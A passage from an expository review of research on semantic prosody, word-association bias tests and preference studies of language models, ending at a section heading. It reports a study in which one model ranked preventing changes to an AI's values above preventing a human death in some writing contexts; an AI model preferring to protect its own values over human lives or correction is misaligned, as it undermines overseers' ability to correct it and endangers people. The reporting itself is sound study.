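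The reversal is partly due to a weakness of the test. Words such as "astronomy" and "hers" were rare in the collection, so a few articles could move their embeddings a long way, and each rare word counts as much in the average as a common one. Scores can also differ between corpora. The instruments-and-weapons score was 1.32 in the New York Times but only 0.11, which was not significant, in the Wikipedia collection. The score of a common verb like "cause" would probably be harder to shift, because its collocates come from so many documents. Nobody appears to have traced that score to particular documents. Doing so could show whether it depends mainly on accident reports and medical news or on writing of every kind.

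### Do the scores match people's reactions?

*Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data* (Bhatia and Walasek, 2023) compared WEAT scores with the results of 95 Implicit Association Tests, which covered pairs such as dogs and cats or astrology and science. The scores explained 13 per cent of the variation in how strongly people favoured one side. For four of the comparisons in Caliskan and colleagues' work, the WEAT predicted the right direction for all four, but its correlation with the size of people's preferences was only 0.26.

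A model that learned to predict Warriner and colleagues' ratings from embeddings did twice as well, explaining 26 per cent of the variation. It was worse at predicting openly stated attitudes, explaining at most 13 per cent. It also wrongly predicted a preference for Pepsi over Coke. Bhatia and Walasek suspect this is because "coke" also means a drug and a fuel. Despite its better predictions, this model is a doubtful tool for studying prosody, because it learns from ratings in which "cause" is neutral, and this pushes its score for the verb towards neutral rather than negative.

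People's attitudes have many sources besides text, so a modest correlation with them does not show that the tests measure the text's associations inaccurately. Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?*, studied whether readers notice the associations that the tests detect. They built three sets of sentences about Italians from German news. One set indirectly linked Italians with admiration, another with fear, and the third with neither. In the admiration set, for example, one sentence mentioned an Italian actor and another called an actor's performance admirable. There were too few suitable sentences for the fear set, so the researchers took some about Spanish people and changed the nationality to Italian.

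The researchers removed every other mention of Italians from a large news corpus, inserted one set of sentences, and trained embeddings 100 times for each set. The median scores were in the expected order, from admiration through the control set to fear. Then 1,937 German-speaking volunteers each read 50 sentences from one of the sets and rated how the sentences portrayed Italians. The choice of set accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in ratings of positivity, 21 per cent in ratings of admiration and 16 per cent in ratings of fear. Contrary to prediction, readers of the admiration set did not find the portrayal less frightening than readers of the control set did.

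These large effects suggest that the scores correspond to something readers can perceive. But the readers saw the evidence within a few minutes, whereas the original sentences came from a corpus of nearly 700,000 articles. The sentences also placed Italians near words such as "escalation", so readers did not need to notice anything subtle. Müller and colleagues asked how the sentences portrayed Italians, so their results don't show whether the readers' own opinion of Italians changed.

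## When does an association count as a value judgment?

A language model can link "cause" with "damage" without ever treating anything as worse because of that link, just as a reader can notice an unflattering portrayal of Italians without thinking less of them.

### Relatedness, prediction and verdict

A test that finds a good or bad association in a model may have detected relatedness between words, a prediction about what a writer will say next, or a verdict that the model itself produces.

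Words can be related without expressing a value judgment. "Hospital" and "illness" often occur together and appear near many of the same words, but that does not make hospitals bad. Collocate counts and embedding-association tests both measure this relatedness. A language model's prediction also takes the preceding text into account. A model that gives "delays" a high probability after "The new road caused" may simply be right about how people write about roads. An association becomes a value judgment, or verdict, when it leads the model to treat something as better or worse in its own answer. For example, an assistant that has read that a road "caused" changes in traffic might advise a council not to build another.

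Predictions are hard to distinguish from value judgments in a language model, because the model produces both by predicting tokens. One practical approach is to ask whose opinion the text expresses. If a prompt ends with "The angry residents called the road", a harsh continuation is a prediction about the residents. If a user asks an assistant whether the road was a good idea, the answer is the assistant's own, and the user may act on it. A base model has no consistent persona, so its rating of the road may only be a guess about what some unnamed writer would say.

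A verdict in this sense doesn't require feelings. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological tests of models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) use terms such as "values" for systematic patterns of response, without assuming any psychological state behind them.

Psychologists draw a similar distinction in people. Olson, Fazio and Han describe "extrapersonal associations", which are in a person's memory but do not contribute to their attitude. Someone may know that advertisements link a perfume with glamour and still dislike the perfume. When Olson and Fazio (2004) revised the Implicit Association Test to reduce the influence of such associations, White participants showed less racial prejudice, and their scores matched their stated attitudes and intentions more closely. The closer match could also mean that the revised test made it easier for people to present themselves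 well.

### When following a prosody is reasonable

A model that judges an outcome more harshly after "cause" is not necessarily making a mistake. Suppose that good and bad outcomes are equally common, and that writers use "cause" for 60 per cent of the bad ones and 20 per cent of the good ones. In 200 reports, the counts would be:

| | Bad outcome | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Writer uses "cause" | 60 | 20 |
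| Writer uses another verb | 40 | 80 |

Of the 80 reports that use "cause", 60 describe something bad. A reader who knows only which verb the writer chose should therefore raise the chance of a bad outcome from 50 to 75 per cent:

$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{cause})=\frac{0.6\times0.5}{0.6\times0.5+0.2\times0.5}=0.75$$

A reader who sees another verb should lower the estimated chance of a bad outcome to 40 in 120, or 33 per cent. The verb is evidence because the writer knew the outcome before choosing the verb. How much it should change the estimate depends on what else the reader knows. If only one outcome in ten is bad, "cause" raises the chance from 10 to 25 per cent. If the report states that the outcome was an infection, the verb adds no information about whether the outcome was bad.

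The inference fails when the choice of verb did not depend on the outcome. A hospital form may have "Effects caused by the treatment" printed above every blank, or a translator may always use "cause" for a foreign verb that is used equally for good and bad outcomes. The word is then as likely in a good report as in a bad one, and the chance of a bad outcome stays at 50 per cent. A model that still judged the treatment more harshly would be wrong, and could repeat the error for every patient whose doctor used the form.

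When researchers swap "caused" and "produced" at random, the choice of verb carries no information about the outcome, but nothing in the prompt reveals this. If the model gives a harsher answer to "caused", it may have drawn a sensible inference from the verb, or it may follow the prosody even when the verb is uninformative. Researchers can test this by adding to the prompt that a template supplied the verb. If the effect came from a sensible inference, it should then disappear.

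### Four tests

An association deserves to count as a value judgment if it passes four tests:

1. It ranks things. The model's output treats something as better or worse.
2. It is stable. The ranking holds when researchers reword the question or ask it in a different context.
3. It affects choices. The model recommends, selects or refuses differently because of it.
4. It depends on the association. When researchers change the association, the judgment changes too.

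Requiring a ranking rules out associations that show only that two things are related. Requiring stability rules out answers that depend on incidental phrasing or on the character the model is playing. The ranking must also affect choices, because a rating that never influences advice or decisions has few consequences. The last test ties the judgment to prosody, since a model could judge something harshly for other reasons, such as opinions that authors state openly in its training text.

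A ranking is weak evidence by itself. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model must answer with a single token, its choice follows a formula that economists already use for human choices:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Here $u_i$, which economists would call a utility, is the raw score that the model gives to the label of option $i$. Any single answer therefore fits some set of utilities, even if the model just favours the letter A. The utilities are informative only if they also explain the model's choices when the options are reordered or appear in other combinations.

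### Do models have stable preferences?

One objection to the four tests is that no model's output is fully stable, so nothing would count as a value judgment. Researchers disagree about how unstable models' preferences are.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that large models have coherent preferences. They gave 23 chat models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The models had to name the state of the world they would prefer, using one letter. The researchers asked in both orders, usually ten times, and fitted a utility to each outcome with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$:

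$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

The function $\Phi$ converts the difference between two outcomes into a probability. If $x$ has a mean of 1, the other outcome has a mean of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84 per cent of the time.

In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Random choices would produce cycles in 25 per cent of sets. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put software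 logs before the questions.

None of those changes gave the model a different task relevant to the choice. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five chat models make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The models could reason briefly before answering, but the general pattern was the same when they answered with a single token. They made more than 1.2 million choices in total.

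In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has "better vibes" or is more democratic. Their choices differed significantly in 37 per cent of the comparisons between two contexts. The figure for Llama 3.3 70B was also 37 per cent. For that model, paraphrasing made a significant difference in only 10 per cent of comparisons, and changing the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, did so in 5 per cent, about what chance would produce.

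The other experiment repeated the utility method with 50 outcomes. The overall rankings in different contexts were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, and an outcome typically moved by two or three places. But on average 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Exchange rates, such as how much money is worth one life, were less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, though the typical difference between two contexts was 1.55 times. In one striking case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, but in none of them when it had no task.

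These results can be reconciled fairly easily. Both lists contain outcomes that are very far apart, from nuclear war to small sums of money, so almost any sensible ranking of them would have few cycles and change little between contexts. The disagreement concerns finer comparisons. Using "caused" rather than "produced" would probably also make only a fine difference, so we can infer little about its effect from the coherence of the broad ranking.

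A change of context may also lead a model to predict someone else's judgment instead of giving its own. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what a typical Reddit user would choose, while its answers as an assistant stay the same. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate changes in preferences from changes in what the model infers the user expects. They also found that the context with no task was the second most unusual of the five, so it isn't a neutral baseline.

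Forcing a model to choose can also make it appear to have a preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values such as truthfulness and privacy. Depending on the model, 48 to 100 per cent of answers were neutral. For Llama 3.1 405B, allowing neutral answers to these abstract questions raised the correlation between its answers and its forced choices in moral dilemmas from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Mazeika and colleagues allow for indifference by averaging over both orders of the options, so a model that always picks "A" counts as having no preference. Averaging wouldn't catch a slight leaning that the model would drop if it could decline to choose.

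The objection is therefore correct if stability means giving the same answer everywhere, but people would fail that standard too. It is more useful to require that the judgment keep its direction across paraphrases and a stated range of contexts, and that researchers claim nothing beyond that range. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) similarly attributes values to a model without assuming that it pursues them in every context.

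Prosody raises a further difficulty, because replacing "caused" with "produced" is itself a rewording. If a model's verdict on a road changes with the verb, that verdict is unstable. The difference between the verbs must be stable instead. "Caused" should draw the harsher answer in many sentences, with different question formats and in more than one context.

### From preferences to choices

Stated preferences predict some of a model's behaviour. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) had five models compare 72 entities that could receive donations. In separate conversations, the models recommended donating to the entities they preferred, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is a fairly easy test, since asking which of two entities is preferable is close to asking which deserves a donation. The models also answered reading questions where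 correct answers would supposedly earn money for an entity. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference.

Models' preferences don't seem to work as incentives either. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities that predicted 94.4 per cent of seven models' further choices. They then asked the models to write essays and other texts for a competition in which a win would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or low. Judges preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Texts written under a direct instruction to perform well won 76.8 per cent of comparisons. But a value judgment need not motivate effort, and for prosody the choices that matter are recommendations and selections.

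Betley and colleagues ran a more demanding test of selections. They had models rate 100 leisure activities, then asked them in a new conversation to pick one of two activities completely at random. GPT-5.5 tended to pick activities more often if it had rated them higher (r = 0.82). The correlation fell to 0.14 when the model could use a tool that flips a coin. The ratings may partly reflect what the model estimates would be good for the user, but they influenced choices that were supposed to be random.

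Asking a model what influenced its choice is less reliable than varying the prompt. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between options with four attributes, such as drugs that differ in safety and efficacy. A simple statistical model predicted 80.4 per cent of new choices. The attribute that a language model named as most important matched the one inferred from its choices only 61 per cent of the time. The inferred attribute is an estimate, but a model's denial that a verb affected its answer is still weak evidence.

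### Changing the association

People's associations can change without a matching change in their judgments. In *Attitudes and the Implicit Association Test*, Karpinski and Hilton (2001) found that exposing participants to new associations changed their test scores but not their stated attitudes. In another of their studies, stated attitudes predicted behaviour but test scores did not. Likewise, a change in a model's embedding-association score would not prove that its verdicts had changed.

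Researchers can change models' choices. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models favour equal splits when dividing money, but adjusting the models' internal activity or hiding the social setting of the game shifted their choices. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. That training targeted the choices directly, so the result does not show that the model's earlier choices depended on word associations.

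To test the effect of prosody, researchers would need to change the words that appear around "cause" in the training text without changing openly stated opinions. They could train one model on text in which the verb mostly precedes bad outcomes and another on text in which it mostly precedes good ones, then compare the models' judgments. Existing experiments each cover part of the path from training text to judgments. Brunet and colleagues removed articles from the training text and measured the effect on embeddings, while Kozlowski and colleagues moved an embedding and measured the effect on a model's answers.

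## Do association tests predict what chat models decide?

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial chat model to see whether changing an association changes its judgments, but they can ask it to pair words and to make a decision, then check whether the two answers are correlated. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with stereotypes about social groups.

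### Sharing out words between two labels

Their word-association test turns the Implicit Association Test into a written prompt. The model receives a shuffled list of words and two labels, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and writes one of the labels after each word. Half the words belong to one theme, such as weddings and home, and half to another, such as office work. Suppose the stereotype links label $a$ with theme $A$ and label $b$ with theme $B$. If $N(a,A)$ is the number of words from theme $A$ that the model gives to label $a$, the score is

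$$\text{bias}=\frac{N(a,A)}{N(a,A)+N(a,B)}+\frac{N(b,B)}{N(b,A)+N(b,B)}-1$$

A score of 1 means the model matched every word to the stereotype, 0 means no leaning, and −1 means it matched every word against the stereotype. In one run, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy", giving "girl" five arts subjects and two sciences, and "boy" five sciences and two arts subjects. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

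Bai and colleagues tested 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health on eight chat models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3, three sizes of Llama 2, and Alpaca, a small open model. Scores in the main round averaged 0.24 and ranged from 0.03 for the smallest Llama 2 model to 0.41 for Claude 3 Opus. Larger models tended to score higher.

GPT-4 seemed almost unbiased on more direct tests. One set of questions asked, for example, which of two unemployed people had not worked hard enough, without giving enough information to decide. In 98 per cent of cases, GPT-4 correctly answered that it couldn't tell. But when it divided eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words between "white" and "black", it gave all the pleasant ones to "white" and all the unpleasant ones to "black".

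A weak association could still produce a score near 1. The list contains two obvious kinds of word and the prompt offers two labels, so a model may put each kind under its own label. A slight leaning could then decide which label gets the unpleasant words. The score measures how consistently the model leans the same way, and some of GPT-4's leanings were not consistent at all. The table gives GPT-4's average scores in a pilot, in the main round a few months later, and with two rewordings of the prompt.

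| Labels in the test | Pilot | Main round | First rewording | Second rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "white" / "black" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| "light" / "dark" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Hispanic names | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Arab or Muslim names | 0.56 | −1.00 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

A value judgment must be stable. The results for colour words easily meet this requirement, but the results for names do not. The other models show a similar difference. Across all eight models in the main round, the average scores were 0.71 for "white" and "black" and 0.78 for "light" and "dark", but between −0.11 and −0.02 for the four sets of ethnic names.

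One possible reason is that "black" and "dark" also appear in negative phrases that aren't about people, such as "a black mood" or "dark times". The strongest racial results may therefore partly reflect the ordinary use of colour words, which is closer to semantic prosody than to a stereotype. The names may also be poor signals of ethnicity. One of the African American surnames was "Johnson", which many White Americans share.

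### From pairings to decisions

In the decision task, the model writes short profiles of two people and then assigns something to each. In one version, a married couple, Julia and Ben, are running workshops on weddings and on management, and the model suggests who should lead which. In another, a Black and a White preschooler enter a drawing competition, and the model suggests which child should draw "painful" and which "joyful". A decision scores 1 if it follows the stereotype and 0 if it goes against it.

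Across the models, decisions followed the stereotypes more often than the 50 per cent expected of an unbiased model. The test statistic that Bai and colleagues report implies a rate of about 61 per cent. Models refused to answer in about a fifth of the decision tests, but never in the association test. Larger models had more biased associations but did not make more biased decisions.

To see whether the associations predicted the decisions, the researchers had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt. They then fitted a logistic regression to 617 results. If $s$ is the association score, the fitted probability of a stereotyped decision is

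$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.457+0.986\,s)}}$$

This gives 37 per cent when $s$ is −1, 61 per cent when it is 0 and 81 per cent when it is 1. Each extra point multiplies the odds by $e^{0.986}$, or 2.68. GPT-4 leaned towards the stereotype even when its word pairings were balanced, and the pairings explained only part of the variation. In the supplement to Bai and colleagues' paper, the two scores had a correlation of 0.35 across individual prompts and 0.65 across the averages of the 21 stereotypes.

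Embeddings did worse, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.47. The embeddings came from a separate OpenAI model because GPT-4's own were not available, so the comparison favours the prompted test. In Llama 3 8B, whose own embeddings were available, the prompted test again predicted decisions but the last-layer embeddings did not.

The correlation probably overstates how well a word-association test would predict decisions elsewhere. GPT-4 could see its own word list when it made the decision, which used the same labels and words. A model that has just written "wedding – Julia" may send Julia to the wedding workshop to stay consistent. Bai and colleagues call the result "primarily" a sanity check. Running the association test and the decision in separate conversations would be fairer, but a correlation there still would not show that the association causes the decision.

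GPT-4's decisions were less biased when it considered one candidate at a time and answered yes or no than when it chose between two. It favoured female students studying science 91 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the humanities. An association may influence the model mainly when it has to choose between two people and has no good reason to prefer either. Many real decisions are like this, such as choosing between two similar applicants.

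### When the same association points both ways

In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, sort words under the labels "cisgender" and "transgender". The words covered eight themes, such as morality and appearance, with 15 positive and 15 negative words for each. In both English and Spanish, the models mostly assigned the negative words to "transgender". This pattern was consistent for appearance, risk and truthfulness.

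The researchers then had the models assign a single medical appointment to one of two invented patients, one cisgender and one transgender. They gave each model 100 pairs, each in both orders, for eight kinds of appointment. All the OpenAI and Gemini models gave transgender patients more of the appointments for HIV tests, tests for other sexually transmitted infections, and mental health. Most models favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology, breast care and prostate examinations. When the researchers asked directly, every model answered that both patients deserved equal treatment.

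A general negative association with "transgender" can't predict both results. The models' choices seem to reflect more specific links, between transgender people and HIV or between cisgender women and gynaecology. These links are closer to relatedness than to a judgment that one patient is worth less, but they still affect who gets care. A transgender man can need a gynaecologist as urgently as a cisgender woman, and getting priority at an HIV clinic because of a stereotype does not necessarily benefit him. The preferences shrank but did not disappear when both patients had equally urgent symptoms.

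Biased decisions may not always start from an association in the training text. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can develop new biases through their own exploration.

### Sorting words when there is a right answer

In Bai and colleagues' test, no pairing is correct, so a model has to fall back on some association or choose at random. Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, kept closer to the original psychological test by giving the model a rule. In each trial, the model sees one word and two pairings, such as "Male + Career" and "Female + Family", and has to choose the pairing that contains the word's category. For "salary", that is the one with "Career". In half the trials the pairings follow the stereotype,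 and in the other half they reverse it. The measure of interference is

$$\Delta P=P(\text{correct}\mid\text{stereotyped pairings})-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{reversed pairings})$$

The framework has two stages so that refusals are not counted as mistakes. The first estimates how often a model gives a usable answer, and the second estimates $\Delta P$ from the usable answers alone. More than 98 per cent of answers were usable, so refusals had little effect here.

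| Model | Gender and career | Gender and science |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.086 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.017 | 0.002 |
| GPT-5 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

Only the two results for Claude and Gemini's result for careers were clearly above zero. With 80 trials of each kind, the largest figure amounts to about seven extra mistakes. Cohen and Kincaid conclude that interference depends on the model and that developers can greatly reduce it. That may be right, but a model that is very good at following rules will make few mistakes whatever associations it has. People show interference in this test mostly through slower answers, and Cohen and Kincaid measured only accuracy. GPT-5's score is therefore weak evidence of what it would do in Bai and colleagues' test, which has no rule to follow, or of which applicant it would recommend.

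### Free associations in people and models

A forced choice between two labels can exaggerate a weak leaning. Free association avoids this by asking for the first words that come to mind. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, compared people's responses with those of Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku. The people as a group and each model had responded to about 12,000 cue words, 100 times per cue, with up to three words each time. The researchers linked each cue to its responses, with stronger links for more frequent responses.

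To measure whether a network associates "muslim" with pleasant or unpleasant words, for example, the researchers place activation on that word. At each step, an active word keeps half of its activation and passes the rest to its neighbours, with more going along stronger links. The researchers then check which received more activation, the words people rated as pleasant or those they rated as unpleasant. The result resembles collocate valence, except that the neighbours come from free associations instead of a corpus, and words several links away also count.

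The models' associations only partly matched people's. In people's responses, "buddhist" and "christian" were relatively positive and "muslim" was relatively negative. In all three models, "muslim" was more positive than in people's responses and "buddhist" was less positive. "African" was relatively negative for both people and models. People showed the strongest gender stereotypes and Mistral the weakest. Abramski and colleagues suggest that later training may have overcorrected some biases. That is plausible for "muslim", but they would need to test the base models to find out.

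The religious results also show how much the choice of test matters. In Bai and colleagues' study, two Claude 3 models assigned unpleasant words mainly to Muslim labels, with scores of 0.55 and 0.64. The studies used different models and comparison terms, so their results don't contradict each other outright, but neither result justifies a statement such as "Claude has a negative view of Islam".

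Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations*, applied a similar method to morality, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They started from 626 words that an existing dictionary classes as virtues or vices in matters of care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. They then spread these scores through the network:

$$F_{t+1}=\alpha SF_t+(1-\alpha)F_0$$

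Here $F_0$ holds the starting scores, $F_t$ the scores after $t$ steps, and $S$ the strength of the links. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the scores spread. Because scores spread along links, "mother" can affect the score of "life" through "birth".

The final scores correlated with people's moral ratings at 0.29 for Llama's network and 0.28 for the network built from people's responses. For care, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.47. Llama's associations therefore predict moral ratings about as well as people's do, though both sets of scores leave most of the variation unexplained.

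The two networks differed more on vices than on virtues. People's most negative words were often physical, such as "disgusting" and "vomit", while Llama's were often social, such as "betrayal" and "prejudice". Of the responses to negative words, 42 per cent of people's and 36 per cent of Llama's were concrete. "Immigrant" and "abortion" scored more positively in Llama's network than in people's.

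Xiang and colleagues also report that people's responses were more often emotional (66 per cent against 55), but this measure is doubtful because it counts any response in Warriner and colleagues' word list as emotional, and that list includes ordinary words such as "industry". Xiang and colleagues left the link between these associations and a model's behaviour to future work, so the study does not show whether Llama would judge an act of betrayal more harshly than people do.

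### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models can write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran Bai and colleagues' association test with and without this step. They used the 15 stereotypes that had given consistent results and ran each test 50 times.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
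|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The best evidence that reasoning lowers the score comes from Claude, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models, so the difference between their scores could have other causes. The Llama result means little because its prompt included "let's think step by step" but also told the model to write only the pairs, which prevented it from writing out any reasoning.

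The effect also varied with the stereotype. Averaged over the four rows, the score for "black" and guilt fell from 0.99 to 0.56, and the score for women's names and family life fell from 0.83 to 0.35. The score for "dark" and "light" stayed at 0.99. Apsel and Jones point out that these two words have well-known meanings unrelated to people, so a model may not treat the list as a question about race. In a few cases reasoning reversed the association, as when Claude's score for men's names and power fell from 0.70 to −0.25.

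### The same test with "cause" and "restore"

All these stereotypes concern groups that people openly discuss. A training corpus contains sexist remarks, arguments against them, studies of the gender gap in science and descriptions of the Implicit Association Test itself. A model that pairs "physics" with "boy" could have learned the association from the words that occur near "boy", from stated opinions, or from reports about which students take physics. The tests cannot separate these sources, so they provide little evidence about semantic prosody.

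Apsel and Jones therefore repeated their experiment with the eight verbs from Hauser and Schwarz's priming study. The models labelled pleasant words such as "sunshine" and unpleasant ones such as "greed" with one of two verbs, for example "restore" or "cause". Without reasoning, they tended to label the pleasant words with the verbs that have positive prosody. According to the reported statistics, the average score was about 0.4 standard deviations above zero. Reasoning made no significant difference, though the GPT and Claude scores were slightly higher with it.

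This is direct evidence that chat models have associations in line with prosody after post-training, but weaker evidence that the associations come from prosody alone. Apsel and Jones asked the models to rate the verbs and found no significant difference between the two groups, but as in Hauser and Schwarz's study, eight verbs are too few for a reliable check. Apsel and Jones's statistics imply gaps of between 0.8 and 2 standard deviations, with the largest in Claude, so the models may not have treated the verbs as equally pleasant to begin with.

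The verbs' meanings could also matter. People usually restore things worth having, so someone might pair "restore" with "joy" without ever having seen the two words together. Also, pairing a verb with "greed" shows that the two are related, which is different from a value judgment.

### Correction, suppression or recognition?

At least three things could explain why reasoning lowers some scores. The model may correct the association, so that it no longer affects any answers. It may keep the association but override it when it detects a stereotype. Or it may recognise a well-known bias test and give the balanced answer expected on such a test.

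Claude scored 0.59 whenever reasoning was off, so the association was still in its parameters. For Claude, at least, reasoning could only have corrected individual answers.

Suppression fits the uneven results better. Scores fell most for well-known stereotypes about guilt and careers, and hardly at all for "dark" and "light" or for the eight verbs. Developers train models to avoid racism and sexism, but have no reason to train them against associations with particular verbs. The reversal in Claude's score for power also looks more like an effort to counter a stereotype than the absence of one.

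The pattern would be much the same if models recognized the tests, since the tests of race and gender are famous and the test with verbs is not. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, showed that the knowledge this would require is easy to bring out. ChatGPT-4o gave every family word to "Sara" and every career word to "John". When Hills asked "Could you be wrong?", it replied that it had followed traditional gender roles. He repeated this more than ten times and got similar answers each time. The question invites self-criticism, though, so the replies don't show that the model had recognized the stereotype while pairing the words.

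Researchers could separate suppression from recognition by hiding the same stereotypes in an unfamiliar task. If a model only recognises the test, reasoning should lower its score on the published word lists but leave its other decisions as biased as before. Apsel and Jones did not test decisions, but Hirsch and colleagues came closer by asking models to explain their choice of patient. For gynaecology and prostate appointments, the preference for cisgender patients often became smaller. For HIV tests and mental health, the preference for transgender patients hardly changed, and for mental health it sometimes grew. Explaining a choice differs from reasoning before making it, but these results give little reason to assume that a model with a better association score will also make fairer decisions. The models in all these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

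## Does a model judge differently when a near-synonym is used?

The most direct test would be to ask a language model the question about "endocrination" that Hauser and Schwarz asked people, once with "causes" and once with "produces", and compare the answers. Nobody appears to have published such a test, with these verbs or with other near-synonyms that differ in prosody. Apsel and Jones gave models eight prosodic verbs, but only as labels for sorting words. The closest evidence comes from experiments on translation, invented words and reworded questions.

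### A passive that suits bad news

The clearest study of prosody in neural models is Ma and colleagues' work on *bei*, the Mandarin passive marker that mostly describes unfavourable events. They tested three translation models on English passive sentences. A human translator had used *bei* in the 65 sentences that described something unfavourable, and the active voice in the other 59, which were neutral or favourable. The table shows how often each model used *bei* before and after further training on 675 of the 900 sentence pairs. For the neutral and favourable sentences, it shows the models' error rates, assuming that every error was a use of *bei*.

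| Model | Unfavourable, before | Neutral or favourable, before | Unfavourable, after | Neutral or favourable, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 75.4% | 89.8% | 81.5% | 74.6% |
| NLLB-600M | 69.2% | 64.4% | 78.5% | 40.7% |
| mBART50 | 81.5% | 64.4% | 84.6% | 49.2% |

A model that followed the prosody would use *bei* much more often for unfavourable events than for neutral and favourable ones. Before the extra training, only mBART50 clearly did this, with a gap of 17 percentage points. NLLB-600M used *bei* at similar rates for both, and OPUS-MT used it more often for the neutral and favourable sentences. With about 60 sentences of each kind, gaps of 14 or 17 points are only just larger than chance would usually produce.

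The extra training widened the gap to about 35 points or more in two of the models and to 7 points in OPUS-MT. The models also used *bei* more often where it belonged, so they had not simply learned to avoid it. Some corrections were easy, as when mBART50 translated "They have been preserved so well" by dropping *bei* and keeping the word order, which gives a natural Chinese sentence that still has a passive meaning.

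Ma and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to predict whether the human translator had chosen the active or the passive. In the two larger models, the probe did better with the deeper layers of the encoder, the part that processes the English sentence. The extra training raised the probe's average accuracy by about 4.5 per cent in the decoder, which generates the Chinese, but made little difference in NLLB-600M's encoder.

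The original models may therefore have contained information that they did not use. But the probe only had to detect whether an event was pleasant, and a model could represent being praised as pleasant without having learned that *bei* suits unpleasant events. The evidence is also limited because the probe's test set contained only 45 sentences.

What NLLB-600M learned from extra training in only English and Chinese carried over to Spanish. The researchers had the test sentences translated into Spanish, with all the passives kept, and asked the model to translate them into Chinese. After the extra training, the share of neutral and favourable sentences it handled correctly rose from 28.8 to 59.3 per cent, and the share of unfavourable sentences it handled correctly rose from 66.2 to 80.0 per cent. The model had apparently learned something about when to use *bei*, and not just a rule for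 English passives. However, its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 35.1 to 29.5 on one of two general tests of Spanish–Chinese translation.

### Does prosody pass automatically from text to behaviour?

These errors count against the idea that a model automatically follows the prosodies in its training text. They do not show that the models had failed to learn the prosody of *bei*, because the English passives also made passive translations more likely. Passives are about eight times as common in English as in Chinese, and about 80 per cent of English passives with "be" are neutral, so a model that translated every English passive with *bei* would often use it wrongly. Researchers could remove this influence by comparing the probabilities a model gives to two Chinese sentences, one with *bei* and one without, but Ma and colleagues did not do this.

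Results from small translation models are also weak evidence about large chat models. NLLB-600M has about 600 million parameters and only translates. The study's only evidence on a larger model is one sentence, in which ChatGPT 4 also used *bei* for a teacher's praise. Training on 675 examples changed the small models' behaviour, which suggests that the pattern is not hard to learn when training rewards it. A current model trained on far more Chinese may already follow it.

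### Invented words in a prompt

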